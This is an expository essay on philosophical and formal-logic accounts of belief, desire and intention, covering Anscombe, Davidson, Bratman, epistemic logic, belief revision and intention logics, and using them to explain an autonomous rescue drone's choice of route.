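# Beliefs, intentions and causes: formal accounts of autonomous agents and the explanation of their actions

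## What does it mean to explain why an agent acted?

People explain what someone did by saying what that person believed, wanted and intended. For example, she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain, or he left early because he meant to catch the last train. Philosophers call these reason explanations, and philosophers of action study what they mean and what makes one correct. For several decades, computer scientists have used the same vocabulary for autonomous agents, which are programs and robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. A programmer who wants a robot to answer "why did you do that?" in these terms has to define belief and intention far more exactly than everyday talk requires. Whether any machine really has such states is disputed.

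### Beliefs, desires and three uses of "intention"

Believing, wanting and intending that something is the case are propositional attitudes. Each has a content, and people can have different attitudes to the same content. One shopper may believe that the bakery is open while another only hopes so. A belief represents how things are and guides what the believer does. To desire an outcome is to favour it without being committed to pursuing it, which is why a person can want to stay at a party and also want to go home. An intention involves commitment, so someone who intends to leave at ten has settled the matter, at least until something changes. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory on this commitment.

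Intention fits a little awkwardly among attitudes toward propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example "I intend to go home", which is hard to rephrase as "I intend that such-and-such be the case". "I intend that I will have got home" could also describe someone who is content to be carried there. Some philosophers conclude that people intend actions, not propositions. Logicians mostly set this worry aside and let an agent intend that something come about.

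The word "intention" has three uses, which Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes on its first page. The example of a squirrel house, from Davidson's *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), illustrates them. A man may intend to build a squirrel house but never start, in which case his intention is only a plan for the future. He may nail two boards together with the intention of building one, and this is the intention with which he acts. He also nails the boards together intentionally, whereas he hits his thumb by accident. Formal work on agents mainly needs two senses: a commitment to an action or outcome, and the outcome for whose sake an agent chooses an action. A man who has not started building has the commitment, but he has not yet done anything for the sake of the squirrel house.

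Philosophers disagree about which use of "intention" is basic. Anscombe began from intentional action. Davidson at first thought that "the intention with which he did it" only redescribed the action in terms of the reason for it, and did not name a state of the person. He later gave this up because a man can intend to build a squirrel house before he has done anything about it, and then there is no action to redescribe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers since have followed him in treating intention as a state of mind. A minority, following Anscombe, hold that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it. That view has trouble with plans that need no preparation, such as a plan to blink at three o'clock tomorrow.

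### Anscombe's question

On Anscombe's account, an action is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* calls this approach strikingly social, and it does start from something one person asks another. The question does not apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary. It still applies if the answer is "for no particular reason". It is hard to define the right sense of "Why?" without circularity, because people also ask why about things nobody did for a reason. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a why-question by giving a cause, not a reason for acting.

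One action can have many descriptions, and the agent may know it under only some of them. In Anscombe's example, a man at a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water, replenishing a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. If he means to poison them, the descriptions form an order: he moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the household. Each answer to "Why?" supplies the next description, and the last one gives the intention behind the whole action.

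Suppose that he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his usual job. Anscombe held that this answer does not mark the poisoning as intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead counts the poisoning as intentional, although he does not intend their deaths. Either way, there is a difference between what an agent aims at and what it knowingly brings about, and a definition of intention has to draw a line between the two.

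### Davidson's argument that reasons are causes

Anscombe held that a motive is not a cause. Many philosophers of the time agreed, according to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the dispute. On their view, the sentence "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" does not cite the decision as a cause of the kneeling.

Davidson attacked this position in a 1963 essay, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". He defined a "primary reason" as a pro attitude towards actions of some kind (a want, a sense of duty, a passing fancy) together with a belief that the action in hand is of that kind. Like Anscombe, he held that a reason explains an action only under some descriptions. Somebody flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action, and wanting the light on explains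 it as flipping the switch but not as alerting the prowler.

Causes enter the explanation because a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, a man may want to lose weight, believe that exercise would help, and exercise, yet go to the gym only because a friend goes. According to Davidson, the difference between "he exercised and he wanted to lose weight" and "he exercised because he wanted to lose weight" is that in the second case the want and the belief caused him to exercise.

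Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a pattern. In an example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, a driver raises his arm, and the movement makes sense once we learn that he was signalling a turn. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions in this way. But a driver who is approaching a turn and knows that he should signal, and how, has a reason to raise his arm, and he may still have raised it to wave at somebody. The pattern includes both the reason and the action but not the connection between them, so it isn't enough to explain why he raised his arm.

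Davidson himself argued that, without a satisfactory alternative, only the causal account promises to explain the connection between a reason and an action. Later philosophers, among them George Wilson and Carl Ginet, have offered an alternative in which "in order to" is a basic relation that needs no causal analysis. They can say that the man exercised in order to lose weight and not in order to see his friend. But it is much less clear what, on their view, makes the first explanation true and the second false, and on this point the causal account still seems to have the advantage.

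Much of the 1963 essay answers objections. Beliefs and desires are standing states, and causes, one might think, have to be events. Davidson replied that engineers put the collapse of a bridge down to a structural defect, and that a suitable event is usually close at hand anyway, such as the driver's noticing that the turn was near. Causes are also supposed to need laws, and there is no strict law connecting the wish to lose weight with exercise. But anyone who sees a rock hit a window knows what broke it, without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. Some law must cover the case, he thought, though it need not mention reasons and actions and may be neurological, chemical or physical. (Critics later turned this against him: if physical causes suffice, they seem to leave the mental ones no work.)

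Opponents of Davidson's view that reasons are causes argued that people know their own reasons without observation or evidence, and that nobody knows ordinary causes that way. Davidson agreed that people seldom need evidence about their reasons, but denied that they are always right about them. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and can be mistaken about which motive made them act. So if reasons are causes, an agent's sincere account of its own reasons can be false.

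### The climber

Ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", Davidson conceded that being caused by a belief and a desire is not enough to make an action intentional. He imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His desire and belief caused the loosening and would have given him a reason for it, but he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

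One possible repair is to require that events follow the route the agent had in mind. David Armstrong proposed something of the kind to handle cases like one that Davidson took from Daniel Bennett, in which a man shoots at his victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs that trample the victim to death. The man planned to kill with the bullet, so the death did not come about as he intended. The case of the climber is harder because the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent, between his thoughts and the movement of his hand. Requiring that the belief and desire first make him want to loosen his hold doesn't help, since that want could unnerve him too. Davidson despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an action.

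The example is a problem for any attempt to define acting for a reason by causal dependence alone, though it does not show that reasons are not causes. The climber would have kept his grip without that belief and that desire, but the same would be true if he had let go on purpose.

### How people explain behaviour

Psychologists have directly studied what ordinary people accept as an explanation, which philosophers' cases don't settle. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) surveyed more than 250 social science publications for AI researchers, who in his view had mostly relied on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. He found the psychologist Bertram Malle's scheme the most complete.

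Explaining why an agent acted starts from a division between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Malle, Knobe and Nelson (2007), in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, introduce the division with two sentences: "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous about the results because she wanted to do well." The "because" clauses are identical, but Anne chose to study in light of her desire, whereas she did not choose to be nervous. People explain unintentional behaviour by citing mere causes, as they would for any physical event. Anne's nervousness and the climber's slackening grip are both unintentional, since a desire produced each of them but neither was an action chosen for a reason.

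Malle and colleagues argue that people who explain an action by citing a reason assume that the agent was aware of it and that it made the action sensible from the agent's point of view. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" no longer makes sense if Anne didn't know he had helped. Some explanations of intentional acts don't cite reasons. Asked why Kim didn't vote, someone may say that she trusted none of the candidates, which is a reason, or that she is lazy. Kim did not think "I am lazy, therefore I shall stay at home", but her laziness helps explain how she came to have the reasons she had. Malle calls this the causal history of reasons. People can also explain how an agent managed to perform an intentional act by citing skill or opportunity, which he calls enabling factors.

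Miller applies the scheme to machines. Suppose a planning program picks one action over another because it costs less. He classes this explanation as a causal history because keeping costs down is a fixed trait of the program, somewhat like a character trait, and not one of its goals on this occasion.

The evidence for the scheme comes partly from the failure of an older one. Social psychologists had long divided explanations into those that cite the person and those that cite the situation, and textbooks taught that people explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. Malle's meta-analysis of 173 studies found an average effect near zero, between −0.015 and 0.095 standard deviations. In six new studies, Malle and colleagues again found no sign of the textbook effect, but they did find differences between actors and observers that their own scheme predicts, such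 as in how often they cite reasons or causal history. These results call for some caution because the same researchers devised the theory and ran the tests, but the older account looks untenable.

People readily explain behaviour in terms of mental states even when there is no mind behind it. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions, emotions and personalities. Miller takes this as a sign that people will expect the same sort of explanation from artificial agents. The experiment also shows that such an explanation can feel natural even when it is false.

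People's judgements about whether an effect was intentional can depend on whether it was good or bad. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe that Miller reports, participants read about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme and says he doesn't care at all that it will harm the environment, and 82% said that he harmed it intentionally. When the programme would help the environment instead, and he cared just as little, only 23% said that he helped it intentionally.

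### Why this rather than that?

A why-question usually has an unstated contrast. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may mean why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she opened it rather than Michael doing so. Philosophers call such questions contrastive and call the alternative that did not happen the foil. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door shut. But as Miller notes, it doesn't help someone who wonders why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would be just as good a reason to do that.

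A good contrastive answer therefore cites a difference between what happened and the foil, and can leave out everything they share, which tends to make it shorter. To explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle rather than a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, although being a beetle takes much more than that. The foil is an alternative outcome, which is different from the "what if" that people use to test for causes, where they imagine the cause absent and ask whether the outcome would still have occurred.

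Miller agrees with many others that every why-question contrasts what happened with a foil, stated or not. Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, whom he also cites, disagree. They say that people sometimes only want to know how a fact came about, usually out of curiosity, and that the answer must then give the unbroken chain of causes behind it. On their view, people ask for contrasts when something has surprised them. This narrower claim about contrasts seems safer, and it covers most of what people want to know about an agent, since they mainly ask when it has done something they did not expect.

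### A drone, a controller and a storm

*Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Khan, 2022) gives an example that brings these distinctions together. A rescue drone has to reach a destination by one of two routes, each through a single waypoint. There is a thunderstorm at the waypoint on its planned route. A controller on the same mission knows about the storm, but the drone does not. The drone does know that the other waypoint is clear.

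The drone takes off. The controller sends it a warning that there is a storm at the planned waypoint, and then, as a separate message, a request to visit the clear one. Khan makes two simplifying assumptions: the drone adopts every request from the controller as a goal, and it cannot fly to a place where it knows there is a storm. It flies to the clear waypoint and from there to its destination. Someone who knew only the original plan asks why it went that way. There are at least four answers:

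- It was at the clear waypoint because it flew there. This names the act that produced the result. It is true, and Khan calls it obvious and "hardly useful".
- It believed that there was a storm on the route it had planned.
- It intended to visit the clear waypoint.
- The controller had sent it a message. Khan singles out the request, as the cause of the drone's intention.

One could then ask why the controller made the request, and Khan suggests that the reason might be a prior commitment to safety.

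The best answer depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind. If the questioner expected the drone at the planned waypoint, the belief about the storm explains the detour. If the alternative was to land and wait, that belief is not enough, and the answer has to mention that the drone still intended to reach its destination. If the questioner wants to know where the decision to detour came from, the answer has to mention the controller.

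The warning had already closed one of the only two routes, so a drone that still intended to reach its destination would have had to pass the clear waypoint even if the controller had requested nothing. Khan traces the intention to the request, but whether the request, the warning or both caused the detour depends on what counts as a cause, and on exactly what the drone believed and intended after each message.

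## How can logic represent what an agent believes?

Khan's account of the detour depends on what the drone believed after each message, so it needs an exact definition of belief. The usual definition goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent that lacks information must consider several ways the world might be, and each thing it learns rules some of them out. The agent believes whatever is true in all the ways that remain.

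### Possible worlds

A possible world here is a description of one way things might be, covering every fact the modeller cares about. With two such facts there are four worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who cannot see her yard and wonders whether it contains a hen and whether it contains a dog. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks. If there is a hen and no dog, Zoe can rule out the two worlds without a hen, but she cannot tell the world with only a hen from the world with both animals. She knows there is a hen, because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

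The model consists of a set of worlds, the facts that hold in each, and an accessibility relation between worlds. World v is accessible from world w if an agent in w would regard v as possible. "The agent believes p", written Bp, is true at w exactly when p is true at every world accessible from w. Knowledge is defined the same way, but with its own accessibility relation. Since Bp is true or false at each world, an agent can also have beliefs about its beliefs, such as BBp.

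Each of the main principles about belief matches a property of the accessibility relation. The names are historical.

| Axiom | Formula | Property of the relation |
|---|---|---|
| K | If B(if p then q) and Bp, then Bq | None: it holds in every such model |
| D | If Bp, then not B(not p) | Some world is accessible from every world |
| 4 | If Bp, then BBp | If v is accessible from w, and u from v, then u is accessible from w |
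| 5 | If not Bp, then B(not Bp) | If v and u are both accessible from w, each is accessible from the other |
| T | If Bp, then p | Every world is accessible from itself |

D keeps beliefs consistent. If no world were accessible, every statement would trivially hold in all the accessible worlds, and the agent would believe everything, including contradictions. T separates knowledge from belief, because people can believe falsehoods but cannot know them. Many authors use K, D, 4 and 5 for belief and add T for knowledge. With a single agent, this gives a very simple model, which Halpern and Pucella describe in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* as one set of worlds that the agent considers possible. The set must have at least one member for belief, and it must include the actual world for knowledge.

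Axioms 4 and 5 concern introspection. Hintikka accepted 4 but rejected 5. An agent that satisfies both, along with D, is never wrong about what it believes, so its honest report of its beliefs would be accurate. People are probably sometimes wrong about what they believe. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, describe an employer who claims to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. On one reading, the employer believes that candidates of that gender are better qualified, but falsely believes that he or she does not believe this.

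Strong introspection also causes trouble when a model includes both knowledge and belief. Consider two seemingly harmless assumptions: agents believe whatever they know, and whenever they believe something, they also believe that they know it. If an agent does not know p, then by axiom 5 for knowledge it knows, and so believes, that it does not know p. By D, it cannot also believe that it knows p, so it does not believe p. Every belief is therefore knowledge, and no agent can be mistaken. A modeller has to give up at least one of the assumptions.

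### The drone's two worlds

The relevant fact for the drone is whether there is a storm at the planned waypoint, which gives two worlds, *storm* and *clear*. The actual world is *storm*, but at the start the drone does not know this. It can't know that the waypoint is clear either, since that is false, so it must consider both worlds possible. Khan defines "knowing whether" p as knowing p or knowing that p is false. The drone knows whether there is a storm at the other waypoint, but not at the planned one.

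In Khan's theory, the controller can inform the drone of something only if the controller knows it and does not know that the drone already knows it. Both conditions hold for the storm. The message removes *clear* from the worlds the drone considers possible. Only *storm* is left, so the drone now knows there is a storm.

The drone avoids a place only if it knows about a storm there, so before the warning it could have flown straight to the planned waypoint. It would then have been fair to say that it did so because it did not know about the storm, but false to say that it did so because it believed the waypoint was clear.

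### When news contradicts a belief

Removing worlds works in this example because the controller can only send true messages and the drone starts with no false beliefs. If the drone had wrongly believed that the waypoint was clear, *clear* would have been its only accessible world. The warning would have removed that world, leaving none, and the drone would have believed everything. Belardinelli and Zhang show the same failure with Alice, who believes she locked her office door until Bob tells her it was open.

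The best-known account of what should happen instead is the AGM model, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists six basic postulates for revising that set by new information p:

- Closure: the new set contains all its own logical consequences.
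- Success: the new set contains p.
- Inclusion: it contains nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs together with p.
- Vacuity: if p is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds p and gives up nothing.
- Consistency: the new set is consistent unless p contradicts itself.
- Extensionality: logically equivalent sentences have the same effect.

Two more together require that revising by "p and q" give the same result as revising by p and then adding q, provided that q is compatible with the beliefs after the first step.

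The postulates leave open which old beliefs the agent should give up. Adam Grove showed in 1988 that an agent satisfies all eight exactly when it ranks worlds by how far they are from its current beliefs and, on learning p, believes whatever holds in all the nearest worlds where p is true. Wolfgang Spohn assigned each world a numerical rank, with 0 for the most plausible. The agent believes whatever holds in all worlds of rank 0.

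Delgrande and Levesque, in *Belief Revision with Sensing and Fallible Actions*, give a rule for changing the plausibility ranks. Suppose the drone's weather sensor reports clear air at the waypoint, and the drone trusts it. The season is stormy, so if the sensor is broken, a storm is more plausible than clear air. The least plausible case is a storm that a working sensor has missed. The controller then warns of a storm. The rule lowers the rank of every storm world by 1, which brings the most plausible of them to 0. It raises the rank of every clear world by 4, one more than the highest rank in use. The last column shows a gentler rule, from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, which raises the clear worlds by only 1.

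| World | Before | After the warning | After, gentler rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, sensor works | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Storm, sensor broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear, sensor broken | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Storm, sensor works | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Under either rule the drone now believes that there is a storm and that its sensor is broken, though nobody told it the sensor was broken. The rules give different results if a technician then reports that the sensor works. Under the first rule, the best remaining world has a storm (2 against 4), and the drone still believes the controller. Under the gentler rule, the best remaining world is clear (1 against 2), and the drone returns to its original belief. Two drones that start with the same ranks and receive the same messages can therefore do opposite things. Explaining why requires knowing how each revises its beliefs.

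Whoever builds the model also has to assign each world a rank. Klassen (2021), in *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes*, proposes counting the abnormal things that would have to be true in a world, with extra weight for the very strange ones.

Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates because it requires an agent to believe whatever it is told. In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only claims that it finds credible and ignores the rest. New information can also report a change in the world. Suppose I know that there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If you tell me that there is a book, I should conclude that there is no magazine. If you tell me that someone has just put a book there, I should not conclude this. Logicians call the first case revision and the second update. *Selective Credibility-Limited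 Belief Update* (2026) develops a form of update in which an agent can accept part of a compound report.

Hedged information is even harder to represent. If the controller says only that there *might* be a storm, a drone that believed the waypoint was clear should suspend judgement without forming any new belief about the weather. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that, in a precise sense, plausibility rankings cannot represent this kind of change. Their alternative adds worlds to those the agent considers possible, whereas a plain announcement would remove some.

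A set of beliefs also does not show which beliefs depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these two beliefs independently. Bob infers how Smith will vote from the party's position, because he believes she will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party opposes the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to. A belief base can capture this difference because it lists only the beliefs that the agent holds independently, from which the others are derived. This seems to be an improvement for explaining actions, because people who ask why an agent believed something often want to know what the belief was based on.

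### Acting, sensing and making mistakes

The situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world, combines belief with action. A situation is a history, made up of a starting point and the sequence of actions that follows it. The theory can describe what is true at the start separately from what the agent believes then, as in *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025). Situations serve as possible worlds, so the agent's uncertainty is about which history it is in.

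Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque gave the standard rule for how this uncertainty changes. After an action, the agent adds that action to each history it considered possible, then discards any history in which the action's sensor would have given a different reading from the actual one. Taking off gives no reading, so the drone adds a step to both its *storm* and *clear* histories and learns nothing about the weather. If it scanned the waypoint with an accurate radar, it would detect the storm and discard the *clear* history.

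In *An Account of Intensional and Extensional Actions, and its Application to Belief*, Claßen and Delgrande illustrate a flaw in the rule using a robot arm that lifts iron objects with an electromagnet. The agent does not know whether the current is on, and it performs a pickup without observing the result. Standard versions of the rule discard every history in which the action was impossible, including all those with the current off. The agent therefore comes to believe, without evidence, that the current is on and that it has lifted the object. Claßen and Delgrande instead let an impossible action leave the world unchanged, which keeps the histories with the current off.

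Agents can also be wrong about what they have done. In bad light, an agent that means to flip the centre switch may flip the left one instead, and will then believe that the left switch is still off. This belief cannot be inferred from a log of what physically happened, so Delgrande and Levesque keep a separate record of the actions the agent thinks it performed.

In their main example, an agent tries to paint an object red without knowing its original colour. The object is not red to begin with, and the attempt fails. The agent considers four histories. The two in which the painting worked have rank 0 and the two in which it failed have rank 1, so the agent believes that the object is now red. It then checks the colour and finds that the object is not red. Only one history fits this observation, the one in which the object was not red originally and the painting failed. That history's rank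 falls from 1 to 0, while the ranks of the other three rise by 2. The agent now believes that its attempt failed, and if it tries to paint the object again, that belief is the natural explanation.

### Believing too much

Axiom K holds in every possible-worlds model. As a result, an agent in such a model believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the proof. It also believes every logical truth. This is called the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose that the drone's beliefs about its battery, the wind and the distance together imply that it cannot reach its destination, but its program never does the calculation. According to the model, the drone believes that it can't get there. If it sets off anyway, someone who uses the model to explain this will look for an odd motive, when the drone had merely failed to do the calculation.

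The philosopher Isaac Levi reads the model as describing what agents are committed to believing, which may differ from what they actually believe. This reasonably defends the model as a standard of rationality, but it doesn't help to explain what an agent did. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to weaken the model itself.

The syntactic approach lists the sentences that the agent believes, and the list need not include their consequences. *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) adds a set of sentences of which the agent is aware. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in all accessible worlds and the agent is aware of it. A drone that had never considered whether it could reach its destination would then have no explicit belief on the question. Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent a procedure that returns "yes", "no" or "?" for a sentence,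 and the agent knows the sentences that get a "yes". The last approach lets the agent consider impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic fail.

All four can represent any finite collection of beliefs if the agent is allowed to regard no ordinary world as possible. But then no general principle about belief holds, and one can no longer infer any of an agent's beliefs from its others. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing idealisation against the agent's logical abilities. For a programmed agent, the program itself can set the balance. In *Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing* (2023), explicit beliefs are the items in the agent's belief base, implicit beliefs are whatever follows from them, and the accessible worlds are computed from the base. Song (2022) also computes awareness from the belief base, so the modeller does not have to stipulate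 it.

### Degrees of belief

In the logics described so far, an agent either believes something or does not. Many researchers prefer to assign probabilities to an agent's beliefs, so that a drone might consider a storm 30% likely. Probabilities are often easy to estimate from data, but as Klassen points out, the data may not exist, and people find it hard to put numbers on their own confidence.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* includes a proposal to connect the two approaches by counting an agent as believing whatever it considers likely enough. This conflicts with the standard model, in which anyone who believes two things also believes their conjunction. Suppose the threshold is 85%, and the drone gives a 90% chance of clear air at the waypoint and, independently, 90% at the destination. It then believes each of these but not their conjunction,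 which has an 81% chance. People may not always believe such conjunctions either. In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every sentence in a book and also believes that the book contains errors.

Plausibility ranks record that some possibilities are more far-fetched than others, but not how likely any of them is. This is often not enough to explain risky choices. For example, a drone that considers a storm 30% likely may reasonably fly if the mission is urgent and wait if it is not. Saying that the drone believed there was a storm, or that it did not, fails to explain the difference.

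### Checking an explanation

One can use these models to test whether an agent held the belief that is said to explain its action. The test is whether the belief is true in all the worlds that the agent considered most plausible just before it acted. If the agent may have been wrong about its own earlier actions, the test has to use the agent's record of them, not the true one. A program can run this test for an agent with a belief base, but for a language model someone would first have to find out what it believes.

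An explanation that fails the test is wrong as it stands, but one that passes may also be wrong, because an agent can hold a belief that played no part in what it did, as with the man who goes to the gym only because a friend goes. The explanation "It believed that there was a storm on its planned route" passes for the drone's flight to the clear waypoint, because the warning had already arrived. It fails for the take-off, because the drone had not yet received the warning and still considered both worlds possible.

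## What does an intention add to beliefs and desires?

Two rescue drones with the same beliefs and desires can still act differently. If two routes lead to their destination and neither is better, one drone may have settled on the northern route and the other on the southern. The drones differ only in which route they have already decided to take, so their beliefs and desires cannot explain why they fly in different directions.

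Bratman made prior decisions of this kind central to the explanation of action in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Most later logics of intention are attempts to formalize his theory, and they differ in how they do it.

### Bratman's planning theory

On an older view, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are enough to explain an action. Davidson called such a pair a "primary reason". Bratman thought this explanation was incomplete. As Meyer, Broersen and Herzig explain in *BDI Logics* (2015), he held that a desire only has the potential to influence what someone does, whereas an intention controls it.

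A lecturer's intention to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow gives her a problem to solve, which is how to get there. It also rules out options that conflict with it, such as an invitation to speak somewhere else. Once she has decided to drive, she has no reason to study train timetables. Her intention is also stable, in that she doesn't reconsider it every hour and will go unless something serious interferes.

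Wanting to speak in Amsterdam and believing that driving would get her there does none of this. She can want to go and also want to stay at home, without having to resolve the conflict. She can want to go without thinking about how. If she wants something else more, she does that instead. An agent with only beliefs and desires would have to weigh everything afresh at each moment, and Bratman argues that real agents don't have time for that. They also have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves, which is easier if they stick to their decisions.

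Plans usually start out incomplete. Someone who intends to visit Paris next spring may later choose a weekend, then the train over the plane, then the seven o'clock train over the nine o'clock. They give up the intention when they achieve it, come to believe it is impossible, or abandon a larger plan it was meant to serve.

The theory also separates what an agent intends from what it merely expects. Munindar Singh's chapter *Intentions* repeats Bratman's example of a pilot who intends to bomb a munitions plant and believes that the blast will destroy the school next door. If the pilot has to cross a river to reach the plant, he should intend to cross it, because crossing is a means to his end. But he need not intend to destroy the school. He doesn't look for ways to hit it, and he wouldn't go back to bomb it if it were still standing.

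### Cohen and Levesque's definition

Bratman argued that intention cannot be reduced to other attitudes. But the first major logic based on his theory, presented in Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), defines intention using simpler concepts, namely belief, time, action and a kind of preference they call a goal.

A possible world in their logic is an entire history, a single line of events running from the past into the future. The agent believes whatever is true in all the histories it considers possible. From these it selects some that it prefers, and its goals are whatever is true in all of the selected ones. Meyer and colleagues give the rest of the construction in a slightly simplified form:

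1. **Goal.** The agent has the goal that p if p is true in every history it has selected.
2. **Achievement goal.** It has the goal that p will be true at some point, and it believes that p is false now.
3. **Persistent goal.** It has this achievement goal and keeps it until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.
4. **Intention.** It has this persistent goal and believes that p will at some point be true after an action of its own.

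For example, a drone on the ground intends to reach its destination if it prefers only histories in which it gets there, believes it is not there yet, will not give up until it thinks it has arrived or never will, and expects to arrive by flying.

The agent selects its preferred histories from those it considers possible, so everything it believes counts as a goal. The idea is that nobody can sensibly choose a future they believe is impossible, such as one in which the sun fails to rise. Other logicians require only that an agent not prefer what it believes to be false.

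The third step matters most, but in this simplified form it is too strict. Meyer and colleagues describe a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall, until another student opens the door. The first student reasonably gives up on climbing, though he has not climbed the wall and still could. Cohen and Levesque's full definition allows for this with an escape clause that also lets an agent drop a goal when some further condition holds. But the clause leaves that condition unspecified, so it is of little help in explaining any particular case.

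The simplified definition is also difficult to use in explaining actions, because it makes whether an agent has a persistent goal at one time depend on what the agent does later. If a drone takes off for its destination and turns back an hour later on a whim, the definition implies that it never had a persistent goal of getting there, and so never intended to. We would normally say that it intended to get there and changed its mind, and that the intention explains why it took off.

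### The dentist's patient

Cohen and Levesque wanted to avoid treating every expected side effect as intended. Their example is a patient who goes to the dentist for treatment, such as a filling, and expects it to hurt. Every history she considers possible that includes the filling also includes pain, so all of her preferred histories include pain. Pain is therefore one of her goals in their weak sense.

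Persistence is supposed to explain why she does not intend the pain. Suppose that on the way she hears about a new anaesthetic that may work, so she now considers a painless filling possible and prefers it. She has then given up the goal of being in pain, although she has not been in pain yet and does not believe that she never will be. A persistent goal cannot be dropped under those conditions, so being in pain was never a persistent goal of hers.

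But suppose that she hears nothing about an anaesthetic and goes on expecting pain until the drill touches her tooth. Then pain stays in all her preferred histories until it arrives. She also expects it to follow an action of hers, such as opening her mouth. She therefore meets the simplified definition of intending to be in pain. Under that definition, whether she intends the pain depends on whether somebody tells her about the anaesthetic, which seems wrong. Bratman's criteria give a better answer, that she does not intend it. She is not working out how to get hurt, she would not turn down an anaesthetic because it interfered with her plans, and she would not ask for another filling if the first one were painless.

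In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) accept that a trace of the problem remains in both the original theory and their revision of it. Su and colleagues instead change how the logic represents preference, so that an agent who intends one thing never has to intend another just because it believes the first implies the second. The drawback is that an agent can then prefer "p and q" without preferring p.

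### Three objections from Singh

In 1992 Singh published three criticisms unrelated to side effects. Creel and colleagues describe them and try to answer them.

The first concerns a theorem of Cohen and Levesque's about persistent goals. According to the theorem, an agent's persistent goal will come true if the agent is never wrong when it believes that the goal has come true and does not drop the goal as impossible. The theorem does not require the agent to do anything, even when the goal is improbable. Creel and colleagues add an assumption that agents do not put things off forever, so a persistent goal must at some point lead to a plan the agent is carrying out.

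Singh's second objection is that, under the original definition, an agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action is to have the persistent goal of having just done it, and such a goal requires the agent to believe that it has not just done it. A lumberjack who has just swung his axe therefore cannot intend to swing it again. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of results. The lumberjack wants a deeper cut each time, so each swing has a new aim.

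The third objection is that an agent with two intentions must know in advance how it will combine the steps of both plans. The reply is to distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment without a full plan, from a strong one, in which the agent believes that its present action will succeed. This seems right for the lecturer, who can intend both to go to Amsterdam and to finish a paper without knowing which she will work on at four o'clock. Requiring a belief in success is more doubtful, even for strong intentions. Singh's chapter, following Bratman, holds that people can intend to do something without believing that they will succeed.

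The simplified definition has a related flaw. Its fourth step requires p to be true after the agent's action, but does not require the action to make it true. Suppose a man gets up before dawn and eats breakfast. He believes that the sunrise is inevitable, so it counts as a goal. He believes that it has not happened yet, he will not stop expecting it until it does, and he believes that the sun will be up after he finishes eating. By the definition, he intends the sunrise.

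### Intention as a separate attitude

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stay closer to Bratman and treat intention as basic. Their agent has three accessibility relations, one each for beliefs, goals and intentions. "Goals" here means mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen to pursue.

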